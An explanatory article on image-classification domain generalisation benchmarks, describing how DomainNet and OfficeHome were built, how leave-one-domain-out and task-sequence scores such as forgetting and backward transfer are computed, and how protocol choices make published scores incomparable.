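# Domain generalisation benchmarks on DomainNet and OfficeHome: how accuracy on unseen domains and across task sequences is measured, and what it shows about robustness

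## The two datasets and the idea of an unseen domain

DomainNet and OfficeHome are collections of labelled images in which the same classes of object appear in several visual styles, such as photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. Researchers use them to measure how well an image classifier handles pictures that look unlike its training images. Usually the classifier trains on all the styles but one and is then tested on the remaining style. In a second kind of test, it learns the styles one after another, and researchers measure how much it retains of the earlier ones. Both tests are motivated by practical problems. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) mentions driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that fail at a hospital other than the one that supplied their data.

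Both datasets include alarm clocks. OfficeHome shows them in art, clip art, catalogue shots with no background and ordinary photographs; *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reproduces samples from these domains. DomainNet, in its original release, has 521 photographs of alarm clocks, 500 quick doodles, 202 sketches, 93 pieces of clip art, 84 paintings and 23 infographics. An image classifier trained only on the photographs often fails to recognise alarm clocks in the other styles, although a person who knows them from photographs will recognise most of them.

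Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, the paper that introduced DomainNet. They trained AlexNet, an early deep neural network, on one style at a time and tested it on all six. After training on photographs, it classified 72.8% of new photographs correctly but only 23.1% of sketches. Part of that drop occurs because sketches are harder to classify than photographs. But AlexNet reached 56.3% on sketches when it was trained on them, even with far fewer training images, so about 33 points of the drop come from the mismatch between training and test images. The drop was larger for a network trained on doodles, which classified 68.0% of new doodles correctly but only 5.5% of photographs.

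One likely reason is that training rewards any feature that goes with the right label, even if it has little to do with the object. Surface texture, colour and background all help identify objects in photographs, but a pencil sketch has little more than an outline. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, built test pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another (a car with the surface of a keyboard, say) and found that standard vision networks relied mostly on the texture. Those pictures came from a different dataset, but on a subset of DomainNet the researchers also found that an ordinary network's internal features matched poorly across styles, especially for paintings, sketches and doodles. This fits the texture explanation but does not establish it.

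### Domains, shift and what a model may see

A *domain* is a set of images that share a style or source, such as all the sketches in DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat each domain *d* as a sample from its own probability distribution P(Xᵈ, Yᵈ), where X stands for the images and Y for their labels. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of the training data and the test data. Researchers train a model on the *source domains* and hold back the *unseen domain* for testing only.

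*Domain generalisation* is the task of learning from labelled images in the source domains to perform well on an unseen domain, without any data from that domain. This is impossible without assuming that something stays the same across domains, since an arbitrary new domain could differ from the old ones in any way. In DomainNet and OfficeHome, the natural assumption is that the link between image and label stays the same, so a pencil drawing of an alarm clock is still labelled as an alarm clock. Methods differ in what they assume is constant and in how they try to find it.

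The simplest method makes no special attempt. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools the images from all the source domains and looks for the classifier *f* with the smallest average error on them:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of training images, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction f(xᵢ) moves further from the true label yᵢ. ERM is ordinary supervised training, and researchers use it as the baseline for more elaborate methods.

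*Domain adaptation* sounds similar to domain generalisation, but the model also sees unlabelled images from the test domain during training. A method meant to classify sketches can therefore use unlabelled sketches to adjust to that domain. The method of Peng and colleagues, for example, aligns the domains by matching simple statistics of the network's features (their averages and the averages of their squares) across source and test images. A domain generalisation method has to fix its classifier before it sees any sketches. Chen and Seghouane (2026) still distinguish the two fields this way in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*.

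An adaptation score and a generalisation score on the same dataset measure different things, and a table that mixes them is misleading. Adaptation scores are not always higher, though. When doodles were the test domain, the best overall method in the DomainNet paper scored 6.3% despite having access to unlabelled doodles, while a plain network trained on the other five domains scored 13.3%. Peng and colleagues call this negative transfer.

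### Where pretraining comes in

Models tested on these benchmarks have almost always had *pretraining*, which means they were trained on a large general dataset before being trained on the benchmark's source domains. That dataset is very often ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) compares a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch with a pretrained CLIP model. The ResNet-50 scored 7.6% on DomainNet and 17.2% on OfficeHome, while the CLIP model scored 58.9% and 82.0%. The two networks also differ in design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone, but the design difference is unlikely to account for fifty or sixty points by itself.

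There are two common ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. *Linear probing* leaves the network unchanged and trains only a new last layer, which turns the network's features into class predictions. *Full fine-tuning* updates every layer, which can adapt the features to the new task but may damage useful ones learned in pretraining.

*CLIP* is a family of models pretrained to match images with their captions. It maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of an alarm clock lies near the words "alarm clock". It can therefore classify an image without further training, by choosing the class name whose vector is nearest to the image's. CLIP's developers gathered their captioned images from the web, where sketches and paintings are plentiful. For such a model, an "unseen" domain is one missing from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data may well have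 included images from it.

### OfficeHome

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, released OfficeHome because the existing datasets were too small for deep learning. The most popular of them, Office, had 4,110 images in 31 classes. OfficeHome has 65 classes of everyday object and four domains. The paper puts its size at around 15,500 images; the exact figure, on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*, is 15,588. The counts in *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) add up to the same total:

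| Domain | What it holds | Images | Fewest images in any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | sketches, paintings, ornaments | 2,427 | 15 |
| Clipart | clip art | 4,365 | 39 |
| Product | objects without a background | 4,439 | 38 |
| Real-World | photographs from an ordinary camera | 4,357 | 23 |

The Art and Real-World pictures came from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, the clip art from several clip-art sites, and the Product images entirely from Amazon. According to Voxel51's *office home*, a page from a maker of dataset software, the first crawl searched for about 120 kinds of object and collected over 100,000 images. The team then filtered these by hand for quality, size and content, keeping fewer than one image in six and roughly half the object types. The team said its main difficulty was finding enough public-domain images in all four domains.

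OfficeHome's Art domain has about 37 images per class, compared with about 67 in each of the other three domains. Venkateswara and colleagues trained and tested a linear classifier within each domain, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 66.4% on Product, 59.7% on Real-World, 54.0% on Clipart and 45.0% on Art. Art is therefore the hardest domain even without any shift, perhaps because it mixes sketches, paintings and ornaments, or because it has so few images.

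The list that comes with the OfficeHome images includes a folder named "Clock" that does not exist, so counting the classes in the list gives 66 instead of 65. The compiler of the Hugging Face version believes the name is left over from before the class was renamed "Alarm-Clock".

### DomainNet

DomainNet is nearly forty times as large as OfficeHome, with 345 classes in six domains. By 2018 adaptation methods were scoring around 90% on Office, which made them hard to tell apart, so Peng and colleagues wanted a harder test.

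For five of the domains, they searched image search engines for the name of a class and the name of a domain ("aeroplane painting", for instance) and downloaded 1.2 million images. Many were irrelevant, so twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing them. Two annotators were assigned to each image, and it stayed only if both agreed on it, which left 423,500. If both annotators looked at every image, and the 2,500 hours are the combined working time of all twenty, each judgement took under four seconds on average, so some label errors probably remain.

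The sixth domain, quickdraw, instead contains doodles by players of *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which people draw a named object within a time limit. The game stores each drawing as a series of points with their timing, and the researchers joined the points into smooth lines. They took exactly 500 drawings for each class.

The table below compares the original release with a later, cleaned one, whose counts come from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. The last column shows AlexNet's accuracy when Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on the same domain.

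| Domain | Original images | Cleaned images | Accuracy without shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 48,837 | 48,129 | 65.5 |
| Infograph | 53,201 | 51,605 | 27.7 |
| Painting | 75,759 | 72,266 | 57.6 |
| Quickdraw | 172,500 | 172,500 | 68.0 |
| Real | 175,327 | 172,947 | 72.8 |
| Sketch | 70,386 | 69,128 | 56.3 |
| Total | 596,010 | 586,575 | |

Infographics are hard to classify even for networks trained on them. AlexNet got just over a quarter of them right, and ResNet-152, a much deeper network, got 36.1%. An infographic can be a whole poster of text and diagrams with the object somewhere in it. Domain shift therefore explains only part of a low score on unseen infographics, and that score pulls down any average over the six domains.

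Because the classes and domains come from search queries, the domains differ in more than style. Quickdraw has the same number of images in every class, but the other domains do not. Light bulbs have 12 images in clipart and 482 in painting. Nails have 838 in painting and 23 in sketch, and "nail painting" can also mean a manicure. A model that moves from one domain to another faces a change in how common each class is, and sometimes perhaps in what the class name refers to.

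Both datasets were introduced for domain adaptation, in which a model trains on labelled images from source domains and unlabelled images from the test domain. Venkateswara and colleagues tested adaptation between all twelve ordered pairs of domains in OfficeHome, and Peng and colleagues tested adaptation on DomainNet from one source domain and from several. The datasets suit domain generalisation just as well, since researchers can simply withhold the unlabelled test images during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included both in DomainBed, a software testbed with seven datasets for comparing domain generalisation methods under equal conditions.

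### Several datasets called DomainNet

A score "on DomainNet" can refer to at least four different sets of images. The original and the cleaned release are the closest to each other. Cleaning removed 9,435 images, or 1.6%, though not evenly: painting lost nearly 5% and quickdraw nothing. Papers that give the size as "about 0.6 million" could be using either. The cleaned release is a common choice now. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* has the cleaned total, and the instructions for Dassl, a software toolkit on GitHub, send users to the cleaned file lists. (The original paper adds a confusion of its own. Its comparison of datasets gives the total as 569,010, evidently with two digits swapped, since the 423,500 filtered images and 172,500 doodles come to 596,000.)

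*Improving Generalization with Domain Convex Game* (2023) uses mini-DomainNet, a subset of DomainNet with about 140,000 images in 126 classes and four domains (clipart, painting, real and sketch). The subset leaves out infograph and quickdraw, which Peng and colleagues singled out as especially challenging, and it has fewer classes to confuse with one another. Both changes should make scores higher than on the full dataset.

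Using fewer classes can change which method is most accurate, so a ranking obtained on mini-DomainNet may not hold on the full dataset. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of classes step by step from 20 to 345, with paintings as the source and photographs as the test domain, every method lost accuracy, but at different rates. Self-Ensembling was the most accurate of the methods they tried when there were few classes, but the least accurate once there were more than 150.

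DN4IL is a 100-class version of DomainNet that keeps all six domains. It was made for *domain-incremental learning*, in which a model learns the same classes from one domain after another. Gowda and colleagues report 24.2% and 26.8% on it for two standard methods that store and replay some earlier images. These figures are not directly comparable with the much higher 58.9% for CLIP on DomainNet, which has more classes, because the networks differ and a model trained in sequence can also lose accuracy by forgetting earlier domains. The 100-class description also fits more than one set of images, since OODDB's *Datasets* describes another six-domain selection of about 154,000 images, with 50 known classes and 50 that the model should recognise as new.

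## How a leave-one-domain-out score is computed

The usual score on DomainNet and OfficeHome comes from *leave-one-domain-out testing*. Researchers train a model on all the domains but one, test it on the one they left out, repeat this for each domain and average the accuracies. Most papers follow the version in DomainBed, the software testbed of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The procedure involves many smaller decisions, and researchers who report the same kind of score often make them differently.

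### The procedure step by step

Suppose the dataset is OfficeHome and the first unseen domain is Art. The DomainBed procedure then runs as follows:

1. Hold out Art. The source domains are Clipart, Product and Real-World.
2. Split the images of each source domain at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation, which means comparing trained models with one another.
3. Draw a set of hyperparameters at random and train a model with them. Hyperparameters are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the network). Do this for 20 random draws.
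4. Choose one model. *Model selection* is the rule for this choice. It covers the hyperparameters and also the checkpoint, the point in training at which to take the network.
5. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on Art.
6. Return to step 1 with Clipart as the unseen domain, then Product, then Real-World, training new models each time.
7. Average the four accuracies.
8. Run everything twice more with new hyperparameters, new splits and new random starting weights. Report the mean of the three averages and its standard error.

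Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also split the unseen domain 80/20. They compute test accuracy on the larger part and keep the smaller part for oracle selection, which uses labelled images from the test domain to choose a model.

Each model starts as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer. Every training step uses the same number of images from each source domain, 32 by default, so a small domain influences training as much as a large one. In DomainNet, for example, the 48,129 clip-art images together have as much influence as the 172,500 doodles.

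Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that 20 draws and three repetitions mean training 60 models for each setting. One method therefore needs 240 models on OfficeHome and 360 on DomainNet, before any extra training the selection rule may need. An OfficeHome score averages the accuracies of twelve selected networks (four domains, three repetitions), each tested on only one unseen domain, so it describes the training procedure rather than any single network.

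### The formula and a worked example

Kritikos, Spanos and Voulodimos (2026), in *CrossFlowDG*, write the score as a plain average. In slightly different notation, it is

score = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

where N is the number of domains and Aᵢ is the accuracy on domain *i* of a model trained on the other N − 1. If there are several repetitions, Aᵢ is the average over them.

In the first version of the DomainBed paper, from 2020, ERM (ordinary training on the pooled source data) scored 62.7% on Art, 53.4% on Clipart, 76.5% on Product and 77.3% on Real-World. The score is

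(62.7 + 53.4 + 76.5 + 77.3) / 4 = 67.5

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it as 67.5 ± 0.5. The 0.5 is the standard error over the three repetitions, so it indicates how much the result would move if someone reran the experiment on the same four domains, but not how the method would do on a fifth. Zaveri (2026) similarly notes of his own experiments, in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, that training with more random seeds does not create more independent test domains.

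The accuracy Aᵢ is usually the share of images that the model classifies correctly, which gives more influence to classes with more images. In the painting domain of the original DomainNet, for instance, nails count about ten times as much as alarm clocks. Zaveri uses *balanced accuracy* instead, which computes the share of correct answers within each class and then averages over the C classes:

(1/C) Σ (correct answers in class *c* / images in class *c*)

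The same predictions can give different balanced and ordinary scores, so the two are not comparable, even if everything else in the protocol matches.

### Mean, weighted and worst-domain scores

Instead of taking a plain average over domains, one can weight each domain by its number of images nᵢ, which gives Σ nᵢAᵢ / Σ nᵢ, or report only the lowest Aᵢ, the *worst-domain score*. The weighted score is the share of all held-out images that the models got right. The worst-domain score is more useful to someone who can't predict which domain a model will be used on.

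The first version of the DomainBed paper gives these accuracies for ERM on DomainNet. The shares are computed from the image counts of the cleaned release.

| Unseen domain | ERM accuracy (%) | Share of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 58.4 | 8.2 |
| Infograph | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| Painting | 46.3 | 12.3 |
| Quickdraw | 12.8 | 29.4 |
| Real | 60.6 | 29.5 |
| Sketch | 49.7 | 11.8 |

Three summaries of the same experiments then look like this:

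| Summary of ERM's accuracies (%) | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over domains | 67.5 | 41.2 |
| Weighted by images | 68.1 | 39.7 |
| Worst domain | 53.4 (Clipart) | 12.8 (quickdraw) |

Weighting domains by number of images raises the OfficeHome score slightly, because Art, which is harder than average, counts for 16% of the score instead of a quarter. On DomainNet the score changes by only 1.5 points. Quickdraw's weight rises from a sixth to nearly 30%, but the weight of real, the easiest domain, rises by about as much, so the two effects mostly cancel out.

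Quickdraw and infograph account for much of the low DomainNet mean. The other four domains average 53.8%, nearly 13 points above the mean for all six. Leaving out only quickdraw would give 46.8%, and leaving out only infograph would give 45.6%. None of the six accuracies is within five points of the 41% mean, so the mean is a poor estimate of accuracy on a typical unseen style. A new method that gained three points on each of the other four domains and nothing on these two would raise the mean by only two points.

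None of these summaries is neutral. The image counts reflect how many pictures the search engines supplied and the decision to take 500 doodles per class, which have little to do with how often a deployed model would see each style. Equal weights are just as arbitrary, but have the advantage of being the convention. The choice of summary can also affect comparisons between methods. C-DANN, which tries to make the network's features look alike across source domains, trails ERM by 2.3 points on the DomainNet mean, but the two are level on the worst domain, at 12.9% and 12.8%.

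Weighting can even change the sign of a result. Zaveri compared two selection rules on two other datasets. One rule was 0.444 points ahead on TerraIncognita, which has four domains, and 0.251 points behind on SVIRO, which has ten. He had decided to weight the two datasets equally, so he reports an overall difference of +0.097 points. Weighting all fourteen domains equally would have made it about −0.05. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, since his 95% interval runs from −0.685 to +0.960.

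### Three rules for choosing a model

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers select the model that does best on held-out images from the same distribution as the test set. In domain generalisation no such images are available, so every selection rule has to assume something about how the test domain relates to the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters, and they define three rules for doing so.

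*Training-domain validation* pools the 20% validation parts of all the source domains and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. With Art as the unseen domain, the pool has about 2,630 images of clip art, products and ordinary photographs. The assumption is that the test images are distributed similarly to the training images, so the best model on familiar styles is also the best on the new one. This is odd for a benchmark about unfamiliar styles, but the rule takes little compute and needs no extra training. Large domains dominate the pool. With sketch as the unseen domain of DomainNet, doodles and photographs make up two-thirds of the validation images, although training weights all five source domains equally.

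*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* selects hyperparameters by imitating the test within the source domains. If Art is the unseen domain, the source domains are Clipart, Product and Real-World. For each set of hyperparameters, researchers train three models, each on two of the source domains, and test each model on the third. They average the three accuracies, then retrain on all three source domains using the set with the highest average. The method assumes that source and test domains are all drawn from one larger population of domains (a "meta-distribution"), and that the goal is good average performance over that population.

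This rule looks closer to the real task, but accuracy on photographs after training on clip art and products may be a poor predictor of accuracy on art after training on all three. The trial models also train on one fewer domain than the final model, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. Zaveri notes that the rule needs three trial models per candidate on a four-domain dataset, while training-domain validation needs one. On DomainNet, the rule needs five.

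Researchers can also modify the rule to favour models with no very weak domain. Zaveri's first version scores a candidate by

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × minimum

over the held-out source domains, with λ = 0.5. A later version first makes a shortlist by training-domain validation, and then ranks the shortlisted candidates by their mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.

*Oracle selection* chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled validation images from the test domain itself. It requires no assumption about how the domains are related, but it breaks the rule that the test domain is unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, and ask researchers to label such results clearly and limit access to the test domain. In DomainBed, oracle selection may check each of the 20 models only once, at the end of training, so it can't pick the best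 checkpoint along the way. (They also tried limiting the number of test images instead, but the results varied too much.)

Because of this limit, oracle selection does not always give the highest score. On OfficeHome, ERM scored 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% with training-domain validation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Even a paper that never uses oracle selection may benefit from knowledge of the test domain. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers may have chosen which range of hyperparameters to search after seeing which settings work on the test data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, goes further and calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, since researchers look at the same test domains many times over the life of a benchmark. This doesn't seem to make the scores worthless, but it does mean that a domain is "unseen" only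 in the sense that the training run had no access to it, and that the people who designed the method had usually seen results on it many times.

### One name for two procedures

"Leave-one-domain-out" can refer to the test protocol or to a rule for choosing hyperparameters. The test protocol is an outer loop that holds out a domain to produce the reported accuracy. The selection rule is an inner loop that holds out one of the remaining source domains to choose hyperparameters. Most papers use only the outer loop.

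The abbreviation LODO adds to the confusion, because Kritikos and colleagues use it for the test protocol and Zaveri uses it for the selection rule. *DSP-Reg* (2026) calls its test protocol "leave-one-domain-out (LODO) cross-validation", which is almost exactly DomainBed's name for the selection rule, but it selects models on a validation set from the training domains. A reader who assumed DomainBed's meaning would put its results in the wrong table. Here, "leave-one-domain-out testing" always means the outer loop and "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" the inner one.

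### Choices that make two scores incomparable

The network and the augmentation are the easiest choices to check, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied both in the 2021 conference version of their paper. Augmentation means randomly altering the training images, here by cropping them, flipping them, changing their colours and sometimes converting them to greyscale. All scores below are for ERM with training-domain validation.

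| Network | Augmentation | OfficeHome (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 61.0 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 60.0 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 67.7 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 66.5 | 40.9 |

Using the larger ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 raises accuracy by five to seven points. Augmentation lowers it by about a point on OfficeHome and half a point on DomainNet, although it helped on average over the five datasets in this experiment. One possible reason for these drops is that the networks had already seen augmented images during pretraining.

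Newer networks widen the range further. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, plain ERM with full fine-tuning scored 58.5% on OfficeHome with a ResNet-18, 65.5% with a ResNet-50 and 73.5% with ViT-B/16, a transformer. Kritikos and colleagues group the methods in their OfficeHome table by network, which avoids making their own method look better than it is. Their method scores 75.6% with VMamba-T, well above the best ResNet-50 result in the table, 71.8%, but the two other methods that use VMamba-T score 77.0% and 78.5%.

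Training length matters more on DomainNet than on OfficeHome. The DomainBed default of 5,000 steps is about 46 passes through the training images on OfficeHome, with 96 images per step, but only about two on DomainNet, with 160 images per step. According to *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026), 5,000 steps are too few for training on DomainNet to converge. Its experiments use 15,000 steps there, and 30,000 in a further configuration. The extra training alone gives a method trained for 15,000 steps an advantage over a baseline copied from a table of 5,000-step results.

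A larger hyperparameter search budget also gives more chances of finding a good model, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that more than 20 draws made little difference. Zaveri's experiments use a fixed pool of 64 settings, but each model gets only 200 training steps, and most of its ResNet-18 stays frozen. He also retrains the chosen model on all the source images, including the 20% held out for validation, which gives the final model a quarter more training data than in DomainBed with training-domain validation.

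DomainNet comes with fixed lists of training and test images for each domain. The DomainBed code ignores these lists. It pools all the images and splits them at random for each repetition, so its test accuracy on sketches comes from a random 80% of them. A paper that follows the official lists trains on different source images and tests on a smaller set of sketches, which is the same every time. Using the fixed lists means that methods are compared on exactly the same test images, but the standard error then doesn't reflect variation between splits, as it does in DomainBed.

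In the standard protocol, researchers test each model on one unseen domain and may choose different hyperparameters for each model. Yu and colleagues object that a deployed model has a single set of hyperparameters and may receive data from many new domains. They propose holding out several domains at once and testing every model on all of them.

Holding out several domains at once also makes oracle selection less of a problem, because one choice has to suit several test domains. With quickdraw, real and sketch as the unseen domains of DomainNet, oracle selection gained 0.82 points over validation on the source domains when the choice was made separately for each test domain, and 0.53 points when one choice had to serve all three. With clipart, infograph and painting, the corresponding gains were only 0.07 and 0.04 points. However, holding out three of the six domains leaves less training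 data, since the model learns from three domains instead of five, so its scores belong in a separate table.

Leave-one-domain-out testing also scores each test domain with only one set of source domains, consisting of all the others. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) varied the source domains. On a dataset of printed and handwritten Chinese characters, the ranking of eighteen methods often changed with the choice of source domains, while on DomainNet, with sketch as the test domain, it was mostly stable. On both datasets, adding a source domain lowered the accuracy of some methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, with a fixed training budget, accuracy first rose and then fell as source domains were added. The standard score can't show how rankings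 or accuracy change with the source domains, so Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the effect of changing them alongside the usual average.

Finally, even a careful repetition of the same protocol can give a different score. In the 2020 version of the DomainBed paper, ERM scores 67.5% on OfficeHome. In the 2021 version, it scores 66.5% (61.3, 52.4, 75.8 and 76.6 on the four domains). On DomainNet, its score fell from 41.2% to 40.9%. A paper that claims a one-point improvement over ERM on OfficeHome should specify which ERM score it is comparing against.

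### How papers state the protocol in 2026

The DomainBed protocol is still the common reference, but papers describe it with varying care. Nguyen and colleagues give the full procedure. They keep 20% of each source domain for validation, use no data from the test domain, train with three seeds and report the mean over test domains. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* also keeps 20% of each source domain for validation and states its model selection rule, training-domain validation.

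Other descriptions depart from the protocol in small ways. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) presents 15,000 steps on DomainNet as part of the DomainBed protocol, although the original default was 5,000. It also mentions 20 train-validation splits with three repetitions each. DomainBed uses 20 draws of hyperparameters and a new split only for each of the three repetitions, so this is either a wording error or a different experiment. *DSP-Reg* repeats its experiments over three seeds "to ensure statistical significance", but three runs can't ensure that. They allow a rough standard error, and a difference's significance depends on its size relative to that error.

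Kritikos and colleagues give the formula for the average and state that they trained for 10,000 steps, but their description of the protocol and set-up includes neither a rule for selecting the model nor the number of seeds. Without the rule, a reader can't tell whether the test domain was used to choose the model. In their OfficeHome table, the accuracies of an earlier method, GMDG, on the four domains are 68.9, 56.2, 79.9 and 82.0. These average 71.8, but the table gives 70.7, which puts GMDG third among the ResNet-50 methods listed instead of tied for first.

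## How a task-sequence score is computed

In a *task sequence*, a model learns in stages, each with its own domain, its own set of classes, or both, whereas in leave-one-domain-out testing it trains on all its source domains together. "Task-sequence accuracy" is a loose name for several metrics. Some measure how much the model retains from earlier stages. Others measure how well it handles domains it has not trained on yet, and a model that retains a lot can still do badly on these.

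On OfficeHome and DomainNet, the usual task sequence is domain-incremental learning, in which the classes stay the same and only the domain changes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts*, write the distribution of images x and labels y in domain *b* as

p_b(x, y) = p_b(y) · p_b(x | y)

The factor p_b(x | y) describes what images of each class look like in that domain, and p_b(y) describes how common each class is. Both can change from one stage to the next, but Li and colleagues note that most research covers only the change in appearance.

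At each stage the model normally trains only on images from the current domain. At test time, it must classify each image without being told its domain. Agrawal, Kher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory-Integrated Reconfigurable Adapters* that this setting also differs from domain generalisation because, by the end of the sequence, the model has trained on every distribution in the test. The two kinds of score therefore measure different things, even when they come from the same images.

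### The accuracy matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed testing a model on every task after each training stage. For a sequence of T domains, the results fill a T × T *accuracy matrix* R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on test images from domain *j* after training stage *i*.

The matrix below is an invented example for OfficeHome. The model learns the domains in the order Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World, as in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (Kong, Oh and Shin, 2026). Entries are percentages, and bold marks the domain the model has just learned.

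| After training on | Art | Clipart | Product | Real-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | **75** | 45 | 65 | 70 |
| + Clipart | 70 | **72** | 64 | 68 |
| + Product | 66 | 62 | **88** | 74 |
| + Real-World | 71 | 60 | 84 | **86** |

Each row shows the model's accuracy at one point in the sequence, and each column tracks accuracy on one domain throughout. Accuracy on Art, for example, starts at 75%, falls to 66% and partly recovers to 71%. The bold diagonal shows accuracy on each domain immediately after the model learns it. Cells below the diagonal show accuracy on domains learned earlier, and cells above it show accuracy on domains the model has not yet trained on.

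Researchers can also test more than once per stage, which adds rows and shows how fast the model learns and forgets. Many skip the cells above the diagonal because the most common metrics don't use them.

### Final average accuracy and average incremental accuracy

*Final average accuracy* is the mean of the bottom row:

(1/T) Σ R(T, j), summed over j = 1, …, T

In the example, the average accuracy after the last task is (71 + 60 + 84 + 86) / 4 = 75.25%. This is usually the main result reported, and some papers report no other. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025), for instance, compares methods on OfficeHome and DomainNet only by their accuracy after the last task.

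The final average ignores everything that happened along the way. *Average incremental accuracy* takes the earlier stages into account. It first computes the mean accuracy after stage *k* on the domains learned so far,

A(k) = (1/k) Σ R(k, j), summed over j = 1, …, k

and then averages A(1), …, A(T). In the example, the four stage averages are 75, 71, 72 and 75.25, so the average incremental accuracy is 73.3%. The metric comes from *iCaRL* (2016), which introduced a method for learning new classes in batches and tested it after each batch on the classes learned up to that point. It is more relevant than the final average if people will use the model throughout the sequence and not only at the end.

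Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018) had the same aim in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, but defined accuracy as the plain mean of all cells on and below the diagonal, which gives 73.4% in the example. The two versions are close here, but they weight the stages differently. The first stage has only one domain to test, and its accuracy makes up a quarter of the average incremental accuracy but only a tenth of the plain mean.

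One can also weight domains by their number of images, as with leave-one-domain-out scores. If the test sets had the same proportions as the full OfficeHome domains, this weighting would raise the final average from 75.25% to 75.8%. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of methods for learning new classes in stages, similarly weights tasks of different sizes by their number of classes.

### Forgetting and backward transfer

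*Forgetting* is the average drop from the best accuracy that a domain reached to its accuracy after the last stage. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced the measure. In the form that Kong and colleagues use, it is

(1/(T − 1)) Σ [max R(i, j) − R(T, j)], summed over j = 1, …, T − 1

where the maximum is over the stages i = j, …, T − 1. The last domain is left out because the model has had no chance to forget it. In the example, Art drops from 75 to 71, Clipart from 72 to 60, and Product from 88 to 84. The forgetting is (4 + 12 + 4) / 3 = 6.7 percentage points, and most of it comes from Clipart.

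*Backward transfer* is an older measure from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. It compares the final accuracy on each domain with the accuracy immediately after learning it:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1, …, T − 1

Negative backward transfer means that later training lowered accuracy on earlier domains, and a positive value means that accuracy rose. In the example, backward transfer is −6.7, the same size as the forgetting, because accuracy on each domain peaked immediately after the model learned it. The two measures differ when accuracy on a domain improves first and declines later. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy over four stages is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Its forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, but its backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7.

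Backward transfer can be positive in practice. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by a different angle for each task, so the classes stayed the same while their appearance changed. Their method had a backward transfer of +0.05 after a single pass through the data. Plain sequential training had −0.08 after one pass per task and −0.40 after five. Because the number of passes can change a forgetting score this much, a comparison between methods should hold it fixed or at least state it.

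Both measures are computed only at the end of the sequence. In the example, forgetting is 5.0 points after the second stage, 9.5 after the third and 6.7 after the fourth, so the final figure does not show the peak after the third stage. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues instead average the change over every cell below the diagonal, which gives a backward transfer of −7.3.

A model can have low forgetting because it learned little in the first place. In Kong and colleagues' comparison on OfficeHome, one method forgets only 0.6 points but has a final average accuracy of 22.6%. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with *intransigence*, the inability to learn a new task. To measure it at stage *k*, they train a reference model on the data from all stages up to *k* together, then subtract the sequential model's accuracy on task *k* from the reference model's. If a reference model trained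 on all four OfficeHome domains scored 89% on Real-World, the model in the example would have an intransigence of 3 points at the last stage. Methods that strongly protect what a model has learned tend to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence.

A domain's average accuracy can also hide opposite changes across its classes. Li and colleagues tracked accuracy on the first domain of a DomainNet sequence and found that one method got worse on classes with many training images but better on classes with few. The gains apparently came from later domains, which supplied examples that the first one lacked.

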